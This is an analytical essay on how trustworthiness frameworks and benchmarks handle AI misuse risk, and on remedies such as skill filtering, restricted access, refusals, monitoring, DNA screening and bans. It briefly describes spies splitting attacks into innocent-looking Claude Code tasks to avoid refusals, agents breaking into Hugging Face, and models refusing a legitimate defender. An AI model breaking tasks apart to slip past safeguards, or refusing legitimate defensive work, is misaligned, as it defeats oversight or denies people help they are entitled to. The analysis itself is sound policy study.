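Suppose a framework scores a system on each property and combines the scores so that raising one never lowers the total. Suppose also that no score falls when the system becomes more capable. Accuracy will probably rise, for example, and privacy may stay the same. A more capable but otherwise identical version of the system then can't get a lower total than the original, even if its added capability makes misuse more damaging. The total therefore can't reliably rank systems by their risk of misuse.

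Replacing the total with a pass mark for each property doesn't help, because the more capable version passes every test that the original passed. A list can easily miss the problem. Under Dacon's framework, for example, robust systems with consistent and reliable outputs should reduce malicious as well as accidental harm, but criminals also benefit from such outputs.

The objection is narrower than it may sound, because a model with a better score may also have better refusals. A list can also avoid the objection by including at least one mark that depends on capability and can fall as capability rises.

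### Which safety scores rise with capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely real safety benchmarks follow general ability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models. They then correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test, where 100 per cent means the same order and −100 per cent means the reverse. On every safety test, a higher score was meant to indicate a safer model.

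| What the test rewards | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Coping with typos and reworded text (AdvGLUE) | 65.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model out of refusing (three methods) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
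| Avoiding stereotypes in ambiguous questions (BBQ) | −37.3% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks (WMDP, three subjects) | −81.1% to −87.5% |

The general capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so the top three safety tests in the table followed general ability more closely than one capability test typically followed another. Ren and colleagues found this pattern in around half the safety benchmarks they examined. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. One of their examples is a set of bias questions whose answers are clear from the text. Its makers included it to check reading comprehension, but Google DeepMind reported results on it as a measure of safety.

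A property with a high correlation can still be useful. Patients are better off if a medical chatbot has fewer misconceptions, whatever the reason. But scores on such tests can improve while the danger from misuse grows. The last row shows that the models that scored highest on knowledge of ethics also tended to score highest on knowledge of weapons.

The test of hazardous knowledge gives the kind of score that the scoring objection calls for, one that falls as capability rises. But it is a crude measure, because it follows general ability about as closely as the ethics test does, only in the opposite direction. A model can therefore do well by being bad at everything. To find out whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge, an assessor would have to compare the model with others of similar general ability.

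Ren and colleagues recommend designing safety benchmarks that don't correlate with capability. This is good advice for measuring a developer's effort on safety, because a model can't score better just by being bigger. But it doesn't suit measures of misuse risk, which should reflect any increase in what the model can do.

The study's models date from 2024 or earlier, and later work suggests that some of the weaker correlations are unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, measured capability with two knowledge tests. Resistance to jailbreaks had a correlation with capability, on the same scale, of 8 per cent among 21 models and 34 per cent among 41. Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios had a correlation of −44 per cent among 21 models and −16 per cent among 40. The uncertainty is too wide to say that either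 relationship really changed.

Wang and colleagues also found that models of similar ability from different developers behaved quite differently. This fits the distinction between capability and disposition. How readily a model helps a criminal seems to depend heavily on its developer's choices, while the quality of that help depends more on the model's general ability, so a single mark is unlikely to represent both.

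### Four possible repairs

There are at least four ways to extend a list of properties. The table shows what each would catch in the same four cases: a model that finds vulnerabilities in software, an assistant for biologists, a persuasive chatbot, and a hiring algorithm that many employers share.

| Repair | Vulnerability finder | Biology assistant | Persuasive chatbot | Shared hiring algorithm |
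|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score resistance to misuse | Openly malicious requests | Openly malicious requests | Requests for lies, but not for selected truths | Nothing |
| Read "safe" to include third parties | Danger to property and life | Danger to life | Only persuasion that leads to such danger | Nothing |
| Look for misuse when identifying risks | Any misuse that somebody foresees | Any misuse that somebody foresees | Any misuse that somebody foresees | Shared errors, but not through a search for misuse |
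| Treat capability as a hazard | Skill that outgrows its safeguards | Skill that outgrows its safeguards | Some cases, with difficulty | Nothing |

### Scoring resistance to misuse

Benchmark makers have mostly added resistance to misuse as another property. *TrustLDM* (2026), which introduces a trust benchmark for a newer type of language model, describes two influential predecessors. DecodingTrust tested GPT models on eight subtasks, and TrustLLM tested 16 models on six dimensions. Such benchmarks commonly measure resistance to misuse by sending a model harmful requests and counting how often it refuses.

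TrustGen, a successor to TrustLLM, shows that such a count leaves out whether an answer is accurate. Its privacy test, described in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), gives models malicious questions with plausible cover stories. In one, a supposed security consultant asks how to exploit weaknesses in a firm's credit-monitoring service. Only a refusal counts as a success. An invented answer counts the same as an accurate one because Huang, Gao and colleagues think either shows that the model doesn't understand privacy.

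That is a reasonable way to test a disposition, but a woman hiding from a former partner is in much more danger if a chatbot gives him her real address than if it makes one up. As in the payment fraud case, a refusal rate doesn't measure how much help people get when the model doesn't refuse.

AgentHarm, a benchmark for AI agents, gives an agent harmful tasks with many steps and measures how much of each task it completes. Wang and colleagues point out that a failed attempt therefore counts as safe. Of the 18 models they compared, a small one, Llama-3.1-8B, got the best safety score on AgentHarm, although it had almost the lowest score on graduate-level science questions. AgentHarm records refusals separately from the safety score, so the score doesn't show whether the model refused or tried and failed.

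The scoring objection does not apply to AgentHarm, because its score can fall as an agent becomes more competent. But an agent that is safe only because it is incompetent may stop being safe after its next upgrade, or when an attacker gives it better tools. An assessor needs to know both how often the agent refuses and how far it gets with a harmful task when it doesn't.

Counting refusals also requires deciding which requests a model should refuse. Huang and colleagues borrow a pair of examples from OpenAI. One person asks how to get away with shoplifting, and another says he owns a shop and asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. They want the model to help only the shop owner. But much the same answer would serve both, and a thief can claim to own a shop. In the privacy test, by contrast, the model should refuse the security consultant, whose story is similarly respectable. The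 consultant asks for something more directly harmful, but genuine consultants need that kind of help too, and such requests make up much of the vulnerability finder's legitimate work.

It is easy to score well on a benchmark that rewards only caution. R-Judge tests whether models can identify unsafe behavior in records of an agent's actions. Wang and colleagues calculate that always answering "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five models could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. TrustGen guards against this by also testing for "exaggerated safety", such as refusing harmless requests.

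Averaging can hide what individual tests found. Among the image generators that Huang and colleagues tested, CogView-3-Plus had the highest overall trustworthiness score, 74.96, although it scored 71 for safety. DALL-E 3 scored 94 for safety but 72.52 overall, because it did much worse than CogView-3-Plus on fairness and privacy. The overall scores for language models need extra caution, because the summary table gives 16 of the 19 models identical scores for fairness and privacy. Those privacy scores don't match the detailed results, so they are probably a copying error.

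Users can sometimes bypass refusals, and people who can retrain a model can remove them. Even perfect refusals would not prevent harm from the hiring algorithm, since no employer asks it for anything improper. They would also help little with a chatbot that persuades by selecting true facts, unless it refused to argue for anything.

### Reading "safe" to include third parties

NIST's definition of safety already mentions danger to life, health, property and the environment. A framework could state that this covers everyone a system affects, including people its users target, and that the conditions of use include malicious use. A biology assistant could then score lower on safety for giving effective help with a weapon. Unlike a refusal rate, safety defined this way can fall as a system gets better at its work.

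It is hard to decide when a system fails. If any possible danger to a third party makes a system unsafe, no good vulnerability finder could pass, and neither could a good chemistry textbook, because someone could always misuse them. A more sensible rule would allow some risk, as the OECD's word "unreasonable" does. The assessor then needs a threat model, because the wider reading of "safe" defines whom to consider but not how to measure the danger to them. An assessor who counts the attacks but not the repairs could also fail a vulnerability finder that reduces harm overall.

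The definition is also limited by the harms it lists. A chatbot can mislead a voter, or every employer can reject an applicant, without endangering anyone's life, health or property. A framework could also list harms to people's opportunities and to their ability to make up their own minds, but an assessor would still need a way to measure those harms.

### Looking for misuse when identifying risks

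The Berkeley profile, which adapts NIST's framework to general-purpose AI, deals with misuse outside the trustworthiness properties. NIST's framework separates mapping, which identifies what might go wrong, from measuring. In the mapping step, Barrett and colleagues ask developers which misuses they can reasonably foresee, including help with cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether any of these could be catastrophic. The trustworthiness characteristics come later, under measuring.

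This avoids the scoring objection because the assessment can include a danger that doesn't lower a score. A developer can record that its biology assistant might help a poisoner, even if the assistant does well on every property. Barrett and colleagues tell developers to track important risks that they can't yet measure. They also recommend red teams, groups of testers who play the attacker, to look for dangerous capabilities that nobody predicted.

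The profile covers more of the four cases than the other repairs do. Its list of factors that could lead to severe harm includes the ability to manipulate or deceive people. It also includes correlated bias and correlated failures, which occur when many organisations depend on systems that make the same mistakes. A shared hiring algorithm fits that description well, but its vendor may never read the profile, because Barrett and colleagues wrote it mainly for developers of the largest models.

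The profile's main weakness is that it relies on the developer's imagination and honesty. A company that sells a persuasive chatbot may foresee harm from scammers but overlook harm from its own paying customers, such as a drug manufacturer that wants patients to hear only about a drug's benefits. The developer also decides how much risk is acceptable. Two firms could identify the same danger and both complete the step, even if one then delayed its model and the other released it.

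The warning helps the buyer only if the developer sends it along with the scores for the trustworthiness characteristics. A buyer who receives only the scores will see an excellent biology assistant.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to scoring models for misuse on the grounds that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. A model usually lacks that information, so it can't reliably decide which requests to refuse.

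Their clearest example is a phishing email, which tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, while the harmful part is the web page or file, which the criminal never has to show the model. To be sure of refusing phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write any emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology and persuasion. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would mostly ask about general laboratory work, so only a model that refused all bioengineering requests would be certain not to help. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

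The argument fits much of the evidence on misuse. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 gave it small tasks that looked innocent, as the argument would predict. The argument also explains why refusals work better for some harms than for others. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever the context. Fake nude pictures are less clear, because a model can't tell whether the person shown has consented. But a developer can make a model refuse all nude pictures without making it much less useful, whereas a model that refused to write any emails would be nearly useless.

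Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The correction is modest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that work on models is useless.

A stronger reply is that some capabilities are dangerous in nearly every context where people could use them freely. If a model could design a highly contagious and lethal virus and guide a beginner through making it, a few researchers might have a good reason to use that ability under strict controls. But if the model were open to millions of people, the developer could conclude that the risk was too high without knowing who they were or what each wanted, because it might take only one malicious user to cause an outbreak.

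The reply covers fewer cases than it may seem to. It works for the biology assistant only if its help would remove the main obstacles, and the evidence on that is so far inconclusive. It fails for ordinary persuasion because most uses are harmless. The vulnerability finder lies between the two, because defenders have many good uses for it and an attacker can do serious damage with it.

The essay also predates much of the evidence about cyberattacks. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wanted testers to give early warning if AI became able to automate a complex attack from start to finish. Models have since done this on simulated company networks. This shows that people can learn something important about a model's danger by testing it before they know who will use it, though it doesn't refute the point about context.

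### Treating capability as a hazard

The disagreement is easier to resolve if we separate hazard from risk. Petrol is flammable wherever it is, but the risk of a fire depends on how people store it and whether anyone is smoking nearby, so fire safety isn't a property of petrol. A storage rule can still depend on how flammable a liquid is. In the same way, a capability can belong to a model even though the risk of misuse depends on the model's surroundings.

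Chin uses this distinction to describe weapons risks in three stages. The hazard is a model with the relevant capability, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin acknowledges that choosing which factor to call the hazard is partly subjective.

Some texts already link capability to safeguards. Dacon writes that the level of safety measures a system needs depends on the size of its potential risks, which depends on its capabilities. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that a general-purpose model can come under the EU AI Act's rules for systemic risk because it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act also presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

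A property list could use the same idea by including whether a system's safeguards are strong enough for its capabilities. In an invented example, an old vulnerability finder's safeguards let through 30 per cent of malicious requests, and it produces a working exploit in 1 per cent of the attacks it helps with. Attackers then get three working exploits from every 1,000 malicious requests. If a new model succeeds in 30 per cent of the attacks it helps with, its safeguards must let through only 1 per cent of malicious requests to keep the number at three.

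If the safeguards on the new model let through 10 per cent, its refusal rate would look much better than the old one's, but attackers would get ten times as many working exploits. If the assessor accepts at most three per 1,000, the old model passes and the new one fails. A system can therefore lose a mark by becoming more capable, which was not possible with the original properties.

Subtracting points for capability from an average wouldn't work as well. Suppose one model can do 2 per cent of harmful tasks and refuses none, and another can do all of them but refuses 98 per cent. Both complete 2 per cent of the harmful tasks they receive. A third model, halfway between them, can do 51 per cent and refuses 49 per cent, so it completes about 26 per cent. Any weighted average of skill and refusals that gives the first two models the same mark must also give it to the third, although the third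 completes 13 times as many harmful tasks. The required strength of a model's safeguards must therefore depend on its capability.

The assessor still needs a limit on acceptable harm. Gipiškis and colleagues say that deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable is arguably the hardest step in safety engineering for general-purpose AI, because it requires both technical and moral judgement. Engineers in older fields can sometimes look up an approved limit in a standard, but developers of the most advanced AI can't. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that the moral judgement shouldn't be up to the developer alone and should reflect what society finds acceptable.

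This approach suits the vulnerability finder and the biology assistant because testers can measure their dangerous skills and developers can restrict access to those skills. It suits the persuasive chatbot less well. Testers can measure how much the chatbot changes people's minds, but a safeguard would have to distinguish honest persuasion from misleading persuasion. A company that wants its chatbot to mislead people also has no reason to install such a safeguard.

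The approach could even make things worse in the case of the shared hiring algorithm. The harm comes from many employers relying on the same ranking, and a crude scoring program can cause it as easily as an advanced one. If a framework treated skill at ranking applicants as the hazard, it would require stronger safeguards from a vendor that made its algorithm more accurate, even if the improvement reduced the number of good applicants whom every employer rejects.

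## What can reduce a risk when the system has no fault to repair?

When a triage tool misjudges strokes, its developer can retrain it. A model that is dangerous because it writes good exploits has no such fault, because its exploits work. People can still reduce the risk at several points between training and harm. A developer can try to leave the skill out of the model, restrict access to the model, or make it refuse some requests. Software owners, DNA suppliers and banks can strengthen their own defences, and legislators can ban a use.

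Developers' own measures usually start at a capability threshold, a level of ability at which company policy requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 developers, nine of which set such thresholds. Under OpenAI's policy, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them even during development. Most policies cover biological weapons and cyberattack. Only two, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's, include manipulation or persuasion among their main threats, so at most companies a chatbot's becoming more persuasive would not trigger stronger safeguards.

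### Removing the skill

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a model, by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) points out that a developer has little power to restrict access or monitor use once people have downloaded the weights. Refusals are also a weak protection for models released this way. When NIST and AISI tested the predecessor, Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot therefore tried to reduce the new model's hacking ability before release.

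Moonshot had noticed that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Moonshot removed both, kept ordinary coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained on everything. On an internal test of exploit development with three attempts per task, the unfiltered version solved 90.5 per cent of tasks and the filtered version solved 81.0 per cent.

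That reduction is small. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54 to 43 per cent, and a fourth or fifth attempt would restore the original overall success rate. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts probably help less than this. When Moonshot announced the scores, nobody outside the company had verified them.

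So much skill may have survived because finding flaws mostly requires understanding code, an ability Moonshot wanted to keep. K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security.

Research on filtering from the start of training has had better results, though in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch, some of them without documents about dangerous biology. The filtered models scored much lower on tests of that subject and no lower on unrelated tests. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. They were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, about 400 times fewer than Kimi K3. Biology may also be easier to filter, because more of the danger lies in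 specific facts that a developer can find and delete.

It is hard to say how much legitimate skill the model lost through Moonshot's filtering, because the published comparison covers only exploits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis also ranks it above Astra overall. The filtered model is clearly still good at ordinary work, but it might have been better without the filtering. The filtering certainly makes it less useful to security auditors, who also need exploits.

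Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro meets that standard if, as Moonshot claims, it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the release still adds risk from attackers who can't get past the safeguards on those closed models. They have to use open models, and K3.1 Pro is better at exploits than K3.

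### Limiting who gets the model

OpenAI set the best-known precedent in February 2019, when it announced the text generator GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing people would use it to produce fake news. It then released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the feared harms never materialised, and some researchers dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little because others could easily reproduce the work, though it might set a useful precedent.

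Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, including working exploits for real software. It used the delay to give the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) described the aim as giving the software industry time to prepare.

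Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations to the project, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It expected other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards.

How much such a head start helps depends on how fast people repair the flaws they find. Suppose the partners have 10,000 flaws to fix and repair 500 a month. After six months, 7,000 remain. Doubling the rate of repair would reduce that to 4,000, and so would withholding the model for another six months. Anthropic describes checking, reporting and patching flaws as the bottleneck, and it plans to shift its support toward that work.

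Limiting access mostly harms the defenders left off the list. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but by June only about 200 organisations had them. A private company was in effect deciding whose software got checked first. Adding organisations makes this fairer but creates more ways for access to leak. If each organisation had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22 per cent with 50 organisations and 63 per cent with 200. The press has reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. A developer can at least cut off access by closing a leaked account, whereas it can't withdraw weights once they are published.

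Governments can also cut off access. The US government used an export control directive to suspend access to the successor model, Mythos 5, and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval. In the meantime, anyone who relied on Mythos 5 for defence had to manage without it.

In September 2026, OpenAI limited access to some of a model's functions instead of the whole model, reserving Astra's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that OpenAI declined to name the other organisations. The public can use the rest of the model, but the restriction works only if the model refuses their requests for the reserved capabilities.

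### Refusing and monitoring

Refusals block single requests, while monitoring lets a company look for patterns across many requests and suspend an account. Both work best when the developer runs the model on its own computers.

Both also hinder some honest users by mistake. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack, but the models refused. Forlini reports that the company turned to an open-source Chinese model instead. The refusals didn't hinder the attackers, who weren't using Anthropic's models. If every open model had lacked security skills, Hugging Face's fallback would have been worse.

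Safeguards can lower a model's average score only slightly but might hinder some users much more. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations, and as Fable 5.2, with more safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two versions score 75.3 and 74.6 per cent respectively on a test of scientific research, and the difference comes from tasks where the safeguards intervene. Most scientists never ask about anything the safeguards cover, but a virologist might lose far more than 0.7 points. Anthropic runs verification programmes for biologists and security teams partly for this reason.

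On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it hadn't yet developed safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level cyber skills to everyone, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. The safeguards were difficult to make both strong and precise. When Fable 5 came out later that month, its safeguards blocked or limited work across whole areas, which made them stronger but less precise. Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, though Anthropic is planning a system that would check users' data inside the users' own infrastructure.

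### Strengthening the targets

The main advantage of defending the targeted software is that a repaired flaw stays repaired whichever model an attacker uses. This matters most against open-weight models, which no developer can recall. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new software before release.

In biology, a good time to intervene is when someone orders materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who is asking. Someone who gets advice from a chatbot still has to get the DNA from somewhere. But screening has to keep up with AI. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) found that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After updates, the software caught about 97 per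 cent of the versions most likely to work. Screening costs suppliers money and delays some honest researchers, so a supplier that skips it can undercut its competitors unless the law requires everyone to screen.

Banks have a similar opportunity to stop payment fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. They must also reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending money, up to £85,000. The payer's bank and the recipient's bank split this cost, so both have a reason to stop the fraud, however well the scam email was written. The holds can also delay honest customers' payments, such as a couple's house deposit that arrives three days late.

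Persuasion is harder to defend against in this way because voters have no equivalent of a software patch. Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them reduces the chatbot's effect but doesn't remove it.

### Banning a use

The European Union bans some uses of AI however well the system performs. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) describes the first eight bans, which took effect in February 2025. The banned practices include detecting emotions in workplaces and schools, and building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. A more accurate emotion detector would still be banned in a workplace, and its accuracy might make the intrusion worse.

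A ninth ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), it covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Makers of "undressing" apps want their products to generate non-consensual intimate images, so relying on them to add refusals would be pointless. The ban also reaches general services without sufficient protection against such use, but legal nudity remains allowed, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible, argues in Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026) that removing pictures after the harm,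 or labelling them as artificial, is not nearly enough.

Enforcement has started slowly. A German think-tank found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia still hadn't appointed the regulators they need. One day is too little time to judge the law, but it will remain difficult to enforce against sites hosted outside the EU. The Commission has therefore also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services.

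### Who loses what

Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel call the underlying problem the misuse-use trade-off. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, first published in 2023, they warn that restricting a capability may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. They think such restrictions are justified when other measures are not enough, the potential harm is high, and a targeted intervention is available.

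| Measure | What attackers lose | What other people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Removing cyber skill from an open model | Some of the skill | Auditors lose the same skill |
| Giving a model only to vetted organisations | The model, until a rival releases its equal | Defenders outside the list lose it too |
| Refusals and monitoring | Easy help from hosted models | Honest experts get refusals, and users lose some privacy |
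| Strengthening targets | Ways in, whichever model they use | Owners pay for repairs, and customers wait |
| Banning undressing apps | Legal sellers and app stores | Very little |

Whether a filter is worth having depends heavily on the size of the potential harm, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a filter blocks 90 per cent of malicious requests and 1 per cent of legitimate ones. If people make a million legitimate requests worth $5 each, the filter costs them $50,000. If there are also two malicious requests that would each do $10,000 of damage, the filter prevents an average of $18,000 of damage, which is less than it costs. If each would do $1 million of damage, the average rises to $1.8 million, and the filter is clearly worth having.

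The risk that an AI system will help someone build a pandemic weapon justifies a filter that annoys many biologists. A phishing email does much less damage, so the risk of phishing doesn't justify refusing to write business emails.

### How much to leave to downstream defences

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an earlier essay that safety isn't a property of models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they conclude that most defences against misuse should sit downstream of the model, in places such as email filters, browsers and the systems that attackers target. Those defences can use context that a model lacks, and defenders can improve them with AI. They think that trying to confine a capability to a few companies concentrates power in those companies and is brittle, because a single leak or new rival can defeat it. They also expect AI to spread through society over decades, which would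 leave time to adapt.

Access limits are brittle partly because open models catch up quickly. AISI put open models' lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. A limit that works only until open models catch up can't be the main defence for long.

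But some harms happen too fast for defences that people start building only after the danger appears. Slow patching already gives attackers an opening, and an epidemic could leave even less time. If infections double every week, 100 cases become more than 400,000 in 12 weeks, whereas the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine was first authorised almost 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Countries need defences against natural epidemics anyway, as Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, but those defences help only if they are ready when someone releases a virus.

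Upstream limits are most useful when they give people time to do specific downstream work. Glasswing's partners could use the time to find and patch flaws. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for nine months, but the public had no comparable defence to build in that time. In biology, that work would include mandatory DNA screening and faster vaccine production, and developers have a stronger case for keeping their restrictions until it is done.

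### Where there is no malicious user

Vetting, refusals, monitoring and DNA screening do nothing about slower emergency responses in Chicago, shared hiring software or lost skills. A ban can work even when nobody intends harm, as the ban on emotion detection at work does, but few people would want to ban hiring software or AI tutoring.

An impact assessment can find some of these harms before deployment. Chicago could have estimated how much of its officers' time the alerts would take, and set a limit on emergency response delays beyond which it would switch the sensors off. The EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effects on people's rights before they use certain high-risk systems. But the organisation that wants the system usually writes the assessment, so the harms also need to be measured after deployment, and someone outside the organisation needs the power to act on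 the results.

Competition law can deal with some pricing software. In November 2025, the American company RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, agreed in a proposed settlement with the Justice Department to stop using competitors' recent private data to set those rents. That remedy works because the landlords shared a supplier and its data. It wouldn't help drivers in a German town where two petrol stations use separate pricing software that learns to keep prices high. A rule on pricing itself might help, such as Austria's 2011 limit of one petrol price rise a day, though less frequent price changes don't always lead to lower prices.

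Labour law can likewise regulate the result without regulating the software. New York City requires fast-food employers to give workers regular schedules and two weeks' notice of their shifts. In 2025, Starbucks agreed to pay about $39 million to settle claims that it had broken those rules. Employers can still use software that accurately predicts customer numbers, but they have to pay workers extra for last-minute schedule changes.

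Junior jobs need a different remedy, because no employer breaks a rule by not hiring a graduate. Each firm saves money if its rivals do the training, so governments could pay part of a trainee's wages or charge every firm in an industry a levy to fund training. Some of the money would go to firms that would have hired the same people anyway, and nobody yet knows which junior skills will still be worth teaching.
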